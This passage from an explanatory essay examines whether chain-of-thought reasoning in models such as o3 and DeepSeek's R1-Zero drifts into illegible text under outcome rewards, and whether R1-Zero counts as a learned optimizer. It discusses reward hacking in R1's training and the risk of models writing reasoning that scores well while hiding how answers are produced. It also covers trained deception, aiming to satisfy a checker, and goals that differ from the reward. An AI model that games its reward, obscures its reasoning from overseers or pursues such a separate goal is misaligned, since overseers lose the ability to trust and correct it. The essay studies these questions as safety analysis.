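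Sceptics reply that much of this text looks broken. When one of them asked o3 to interpret a string of words it often uses, the model tried substitution codes and anagrams but found no meaning. Partway through, it began repeating a 14-word phrase made of the same words, and wrote it 14 times before moving on. It's hard to see how the repetitions could have helped. But a model's failure to explain a word doesn't prove that the word has no effect on its reasoning, just as people can follow rules of grammar that they can't state.

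The repetitive loops were far rarer in transcripts from an earlier stage of o3's training, after the reinforcement learning that improved its abilities but before its safety training. Safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought, therefore seems to have produced most of the worst text. But the earlier transcripts already contained the unusual vocabulary, and some words had changed in meaning. O3 is still good evidence that wording can drift during reinforcement learning, though its most famous examples are poor evidence of what an outcome reward does.

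The sceptics' best evidence is that many other reasoning models, including ones from Google, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, write fairly ordinary English. Several of these models are more capable than o3. If strange wording gave a large advantage, the most capable models should be the hardest to read, and they don't appear to be. nostalgebraist describes R1's reasoning on GPQA as long but fluent throughout, even on hard questions, whereas o3's soon becomes unintelligible.

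Even text that looks like a new shorthand may come from human writing. One sceptic studied DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model trained with a length penalty as well as a reward for language consistency. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model's sentences became clipped and it began shortening the names. But the abbreviations often saved no tokens. "Dog" takes one token and "Dg" takes two, and writing the names out in full cut one passage from 92 tokens to 89. A shorthand optimised by the length penalty should have used fewer tokens than the full names.

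The model's Chinese sometimes contained a human error too. In one passage it wrote 也不知到 for 也不知道 ("also don't know"), replacing the last character with one pronounced the same way. People easily make this mistake when typing Chinese phonetically. A language model doesn't type, so it probably learned the error from hurried human writing, much as R1-Zero's "Wait" may have come from forum posts.

### What legible models can show

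The argument is hard to settle because developers rarely disclose everything they did to shape a model's chain of thought. A model may write clearly because outcome rewards don't affect readability, or because its developer fine-tuned it on clear reasoning, graded the reasoning directly, or started with text from an earlier model trained in these ways. Ring-Zero's later training stages, for instance, included fine-tuning on trimmed responses.

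Claude illustrates the problem. Anthropic has said that it used to reward the content of Claude's chains of thought directly, and that it stopped with the Claude 4.5 models but still fine-tuned them on reasoning from earlier models. It later disclosed that it had mistakenly exposed the chain of thought to its graders in some training episodes for several recent models. People who believe outcome rewards make reasoning drift away from readable language conclude that Claude's legibility is no evidence about the effect of those rewards. Sceptics had cited the newer models as evidence that reasoning stays legible during later reinforcement learning if it starts out legible, and the disclosure weakens that argument considerably.

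Each side can fairly object that the other has an explanation for any counterevidence. Those who believe in drift could attribute every legible model to undisclosed training, and those who doubt it could attribute every illegible model to a faulty server or a badly configured training run. Better evidence has to come from experiments in which researchers know everything that affected the text.

In 2024 OpenAI researchers found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to primary-school maths problems could make its solutions harder to follow. Also training the model to convince a weaker one that checked its work made the solutions more legible, but reduced accuracy somewhat. Meta reported that, when it trained a code-writing model released in 2025, gibberish usually lowered the reward and so became rarer early in reinforcement learning, but could increase later if a few successful responses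 happened to contain it. Together with DeepSeek's run on the 7-billion-parameter model, these results show that legibility can decline under an outcome reward, but not that it usually declines enough to matter.

The way GRPO works gives sceptics some support. Sinha and colleagues showed that when two options are equally good, GRPO reinforces the more common one more strongly. A base model that mostly writes clear English should therefore tend to write more of it, unless unclear text has some advantage. But this effect preserves a style better than the meaning of a particular word. A word such as "watchers" can start out rare and spread because it appears in successful responses, and it may take on a new meaning while the sentences around it still look like English.

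The chain of thought can also drift more freely when the answer depends little on it, as was the case for many of the puzzles that Yu and colleagues used. If a model would reach the same answer anyway, garbled reasoning doesn't lower its reward. On hard problems that the model can't solve without writing out the steps, the text has to stay clear enough for the model to use, although a person may not be able to follow it.

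R1-Zero should be one of the most useful cases, because DeepSeek gave it no demonstrations and no reward for legibility, and published its parameters. Those who expect reasoning to drift away from readable language point out that DeepSeek found R1-Zero's output hard to read and had to add fine-tuning and a language reward to fix it. A sceptic recalls its reasoning as much more legible than o3's, even though DeepSeek did nothing to keep it legible. Both claims can be true, since a text can be hard to read and still be far easier to follow than o3's. But neither establishes how much of the poor readability was new. R1-Zero's base model, V3-Base, already rambled and mixed languages before the run, so some of the problem may be inherited.

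### How developers now treat readability

Developers' recent statements suggest that they don't expect outcome rewards alone to keep reasoning legible. DeepSeek still rewarded language consistency when it trained V3.2. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in place of English ones, and were more common when the model had fallen into repetitive loops.

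That is about 34 times GPT-5's rate, but only about one token in 180, so a reader could probably follow most of the text. The increase shows that legibility doesn't necessarily improve from one model to the next.

Keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance only slightly, judging by DeepSeek's experiment, and people on both sides of the forum dispute expect this. The greater risk may be that developers reward a chain of thought for looking clear and reasonable, which can teach a model to write what scores well without changing the process that produces its answers. A language-consistency reward carries less of this risk because it depends only on which language the words are in, but that also means it can't prevent a model from using ordinary English words with changed meanings.

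## What commentators inferred about learned optimization

AI safety researchers have long asked whether training could produce a model that itself searches for the option that best meets some objective. They call this learned optimization, or mesa-optimization, and they worry that the model's objective could differ from the one its developers rewarded. R1-Zero seems relevant because its responses often read like a search, in which the model proposes a solution, rejects it and tries another. But the best-known comments on the training run were mostly about where the model's methods came from and how easily other models could acquire them.

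### What people wrote about the run

On 27 January 2025, a week after the release, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery named "emergent chain-of-thought via pure reinforcement learning" as one of his two biggest takeaways. The phrase overstates what reinforcement learning did, because DeepSeek's prompt template asked for reasoning before the answer and the base model could already write such reasoning. On 29 January, ARC Prize, a foundation that measures progress towards general intelligence, wrote in *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) that "R1-Zero is more important than R1".

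Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, made a more careful claim in December 2025. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, he wrote that models trained on checkable answers "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans", and cited DeepSeek's paper for examples (quoted in Willison, 2025). He also explained that these strategies would have been hard to teach through demonstrations because nobody knows which steps and recoveries suit a language model best, so the model "has to find what works for it, via the optimization against rewards".

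Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was less surprised. In *On DeepSeek's r1* (January 2025), he asked of the "aha moment", "isn't this to be expected?" He argued that "the basic problem solving strategies are all over its original training data", so a model rewarded for right answers would arrive at the usual strategies. Liu and colleagues' tests of V3-Base two months later supported him on self-checking. Mowshowitz compared the reaction to people's surprise when a model deceives someone. Deception is common in human writing too, and he expects training to reinforce it wherever it earns a high reward.

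Mowshowitz also found R1's thinking "very human", and took this as a tentative sign that the method might not go far beyond ordinary human reasoning. But DeepSeek had deliberately given R1 a human style, so his impression is weak evidence about R1-Zero.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more interested in how the behaviour would spread. In the 27 January 2025 issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 397*, he argued that DeepSeek's release guaranteed the proliferation of AI. The next day, Willison quoted Clark as saying that the most surprising thing about R1 was that about 800,000 samples of good reasoning could turn other models into reasoning models. Only about 600,000 of those samples were reasoning examples. In *Import AI 399*, on 10 February, Clark wrote that the startup Prime Intellect had proved his point by releasing 1.4 million samples for training such models.

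If fine-tuning on text is enough to make a model check its work and backtrack, as Clark's observation suggests, then the presence of such passages in a model's output, including R1-Zero's, doesn't show whether the model learned them by trial and error or by imitation.

DeepSeek came closest to describing the model itself as an optimizer. Guo and colleagues expect machines trained this way to surpass people at tasks a program can grade, because of "their ability to optimize performance iteratively through trial and error". In R1-Zero's run, however, the trial and error happened during training, and GRPO did the optimizing. None of the commentators mentions learned optimization in these remarks. Inferring it from the run requires three separate inferences: that the reward produced methods nobody programmed, that those methods include a search, and that the search serves a goal other than the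 reward.

### From outcome reward to unprogrammed methods

The run supports a modest version of Karpathy's claim. DeepSeek didn't write a checking routine, demonstrate one after pretraining or reward the model for using one, yet R1-Zero reflected on its work more often than its base model did. An outcome reward can therefore make a method more common without anyone specifying it.

In its supplement, DeepSeek makes a stronger claim, that the model explored patterns of reasoning by itself, "independent of human priors". This is hard to accept because the model had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including plenty of reasoning, according to the same supplement.

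AlphaGo's 2016 win over the Go champion Lee Sedol suggests what evidence for the stronger claim might look like. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move that it gave a human about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing, and experts came to regard the move as brilliant. R1-Zero's training run was long enough to reinforce options that rare. If the model had had one chance to use such an option in each of its 5.3 million responses, it would have tried it about 530 times.

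People routinely use the methods DeepSeek describes, such as verifying a result or trying another approach. R1-Zero may have combined them into longer procedures that V3-Base could almost never complete. Comparing the two models over many attempts would help to show whether it did.

### What counts as learned optimization

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out the standard definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. An optimizer is a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They call a trained model that does this a mesa-optimizer, and the algorithm that trained it the base optimizer.

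Whether a system counts as an optimizer depends on how it works, not on how good its results are. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle well but doesn't search for ways to do so. Its designers did the optimizing. Similarly, a model could solve equations well by using procedures it learned in training, without comparing options as it works.

R1-Zero's base optimizer was GRPO. The computer scientist Sasha Rush, whom Mowshowitz quotes, summed up the recipe as "Guess and Check". The rewards never appeared as text in the model's input. They affected the model only by changing its parameters, and the finished model gets no reward when it answers a question.

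In R1-Zero's training, a program checked the answers and GRPO determined which responses to reinforce, so some common descriptions of the run are misleading. Mowshowitz writes that a model, once given the objective, "figures out on its own how to get there", and he describes the training as "pure self-evaluations". The model may also work some things out on its own while it answers, but the success of the training doesn't establish that it does.

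DeepSeek did not program a search into R1-Zero. It tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used to explore possible sequences of moves and follow the promising ones further, but reported it among its unsuccessful attempts. If R1-Zero searches when it answers a question, it learned to do so during pretraining or reinforcement learning.

### From methods to learned search

Most mathematical methods don't involve a search. A person who solves a quadratic equation by completing the square follows the same few steps every time. Training could make a model much more reliable at such procedures, which would raise its accuracy without giving it any new ability to compare options. Kang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since reinforcement learning mostly improved their models' first answers.

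Self-checking looks more like a search. Take the equation √(x + 6) = x. Squaring both sides gives x² − x − 6 = 0, whose solutions are 3 and −2. Suppose a response substitutes −2 into the original equation, gets 2 on the left and −2 on the right, and rejects it. It then substitutes 3, gets 3 on both sides, and gives 3 as its answer. The response has considered two options and chosen between them by an objective, making the two sides equal.

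Whether this meets the definition depends partly on what counts as internal. The candidates and the verdicts are in the text, but that text is fed back into the network as it generates each new token. The response fits the definition fairly well if the system includes both the network and its chain of thought. If the system is only the network, the comparison has to happen in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing each token, to qualify.

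The objective in this example also comes from the question, and changes with the next question. A model that can search for whatever a question requires does not necessarily pursue any objective across questions, and the worry about learned optimization is mostly about objectives that persist.

There is good reason to expect an outcome reward to produce real evaluation, because real checks lead to the right answer more often than imitations do. Suppose a model has two candidate answers, one of them right, and picks one at random to check. If it accepts that candidate, it gives it as the answer, and otherwise it gives the other one. If a real check judges the candidate correctly 90% of the time, the model gives the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 50% for an imitation that accepts or rejects at random.

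If half the responses use real checks and half use imitation checks, the average reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Responses with real checks get an average advantage of about +0.44, and the others get about −0.44. GRPO would reinforce real checks even though nobody scores the checks. OLMo-3's zero-RL run offers some experimental support, because the model's use of "wait" became a better signal of errors as training went on.

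There is also a good case that R1-Zero mostly writes text that merely resembles a search. V3-Base already wrote such passages, probably because people write them. Ring-Zero's model wrote that it was looking up similar problems, though it apparently had no source to consult. In its "aha moment", R1-Zero restarts algebra that contains no visible mistake.

Mowshowitz describes R1 failing a puzzle in which three people each announce an integer and the smallest one that nobody else has chosen wins. He asked it to find the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. R1 checked its answers and found that they were wrong, but kept using trial and error without understanding the problem. When he pointed out its mistake, it repeated the same failed approaches and reached the same wrong answer. An effective search would have ruled those approaches out. R1 could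 still have been searching, though badly, and this is one person's report about a model that had learned from many written demonstrations.

These two accounts are less opposed than they seem. People often write down failed attempts because they are searching for a solution, so a model that reproduces the pattern well enough may carry out the same kind of search. Inheritance explains where the pattern came from, but not whether the model uses it to search, which depends on whether its judgment of one candidate solution determines what it does next.

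### What to look for inside the network

DeepSeek's evidence consists of accuracy, response length, word counts and a few transcripts, all of which are compatible with either account. Researchers could learn more by examining the activations of R1-Zero and V3-Base, since DeepSeek has published the parameters of both.

Researchers could begin with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations. If a probe could predict that −2 was a bad candidate before the model wrote its verdict, the network would contain the information needed for an evaluation. A probe might also show that the network had settled on 3 before it mentioned −2, in which case the written rejection of −2 would not have affected the choice.

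A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers would also have to intervene on the activations. They could swap the activations for −2 with ones from a similar problem in which the candidate was correct. If the model then accepted −2, its evaluation would be controlling its choice. If it still rejected −2 and moved on to 3, it would probably be following a familiar pattern in which the first attempt fails.

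The hardest part would be finding the objective. In Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the system represents what it is searching for, so changing that representation should change which option it chooses. Suppose researchers altered the part of the activations that represents "make both sides equal" so that it represented "choose the smaller number", and the model then examined the same candidates and chose −2. This would be strong evidence of a search with an objective, and stronger still if the same mechanism appeared in programming and logic problems as well as algebra.

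Researchers would also need to look beyond the passages that sound like checks, because a comparison that works for the model might not look like one to a reader. *Tuning chain of thought on questions with verifiable answers* describes what outcome rewards encourage as "self-reasoning", meaning reasons that serve to persuade the model itself of the answer.

Running the same tests on V3-Base would show what reinforcement learning contributed. If V3-Base already had the search mechanism and R1-Zero only used it more often, R1-Zero would be an example of learned optimization, but the mechanism would have come from learning to predict text. If only R1-Zero had the mechanism, the outcome reward would have contributed much more to it.

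### From search to a separate goal

Even strong evidence that R1-Zero performs a search wouldn't show that it has a goal that differs from its reward. A program trained on mazes whose exit is always in the north-east corner could learn either to find the exit or to head north-east, and its training results would be the same. Moving the exit would show which it had learned. If the program then made its way skilfully to the north-east corner and stayed there, it would seem to have a different aim from the one its designers rewarded.

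DeepSeek's main tests of R1-Zero used mathematics, programming and science problems similar to those in training, so the model could have done equally well with any of several aims. Researchers could try to distinguish these aims by using questions with a wrong reference answer that the model could predict, perhaps because many textbooks repeat the mistake.

| What the model might be doing | Reference answer is right | Reference answer is wrong but predictable |
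|---|---|---|
| Aiming for the true answer | Gives the true answer and is rewarded | Gives the true answer and is not rewarded |
| Aiming for whatever the checker accepts | Gives the true answer and is rewarded | Gives the reference answer and is rewarded |
| Following learned steps with no overall aim | Gives the true answer and is rewarded | Usually gives the true answer and is not rewarded |

A model that aims for the true answer has a goal that differs from its reward, but most people would prefer it to one that aims to satisfy the checker. The same test can't distinguish a model that aims for the true answer from one with good mathematical habits and no overall goal, because both would usually give the true answer. Telling them apart would require evidence from inside the network, or tests in which the habits fail but a model with the goal would find another way to the true answer.

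DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on some tasks unlike its training, with mixed results. R1-Zero scored 82.3% on FRAMES, which tests reasoning over long documents, compared with 72.5% for DeepSeek-V3. But it scored 24.7% on the general requests in AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 70.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and was also worse at following formatting instructions.

These weaknesses don't point to another goal, because R1-Zero wasn't trained to do such tasks. The maze program seems to have a different aim because it is good at reaching the wrong place. DeepSeek reports nothing comparable for R1-Zero. The model did mix languages in its reasoning without being rewarded for it, but this habit would suggest a goal only if the model found ways to mix languages even when doing so was difficult or led to a wrong answer.

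### When R1's reward rose and its programming got worse

DeepSeek's work on R1 included a clear case of a model scoring better without doing what its developers wanted. No program could check the answers to general requests, such as writing tasks, so DeepSeek trained a second neural network, called a reward model, to score how helpful a response was. It was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses in which DeepSeek-V3 had rated one better than the other.

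Guo and colleagues show that as training with this reward continued, the helpfulness score rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell by at most eight percentage points (the plot's axis runs only from 28% to 36%). They call this reward hacking and say that biases or inaccuracies in a reward model can cause it.

The plot covers about 700 steps, but the released R1 trained with preference rewards for only 400 steps, so the plot probably comes from a separate run. R1's own Codeforces programming rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029 over its last round of reinforcement learning, which also included rewards for correct answers to reasoning problems.

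The plot shows the reward going up as the model moved in the direction the reward pushed it. The reward didn't match what DeepSeek wanted, but that doesn't suggest the model was pursuing its own ends against its developers' wishes. If the model had been pursuing a goal that conflicted with the reward, it should have passed up some reward to achieve that goal.

Reward hacking can occur without a search or a goal inside the model. Suppose the reward model scores responses slightly higher when they end with a friendly summary. Among otherwise equal responses, GRPO would make friendly endings more common, whether or not the model being trained represents the fact that they score well.

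The decline in programming may have been a side effect. DeepSeek built the reward model's training pairs only from questions that didn't call for reasoning, so its scores were a poor guide to whether code worked. If training changed the model's responses to raise those scores, some of the changes could easily have made it worse at programming, because the same parameters produce its code and its other responses.

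In his December 2025 review, Karpathy calls the rewards used for checkable problems "non-gameable" and says this is why developers can train on them for so long. But in earlier posts on X, covered in The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning" for LLM training*, he called reward functions "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game. The two views are consistent if the first applies to rules like R1-Zero's and the second to rewards in general.

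"Non-gameable" is too strong a description of R1-Zero's reward rules. Code can pass a limited set of test cases and fail on others, and a response can reach the right number through mistakes that cancel out. If R1-Zero had learned to exploit such gaps, it would have been following its reward more closely than DeepSeek intended. That would be no more evidence of a separate goal than the rise in R1's helpfulness score is.
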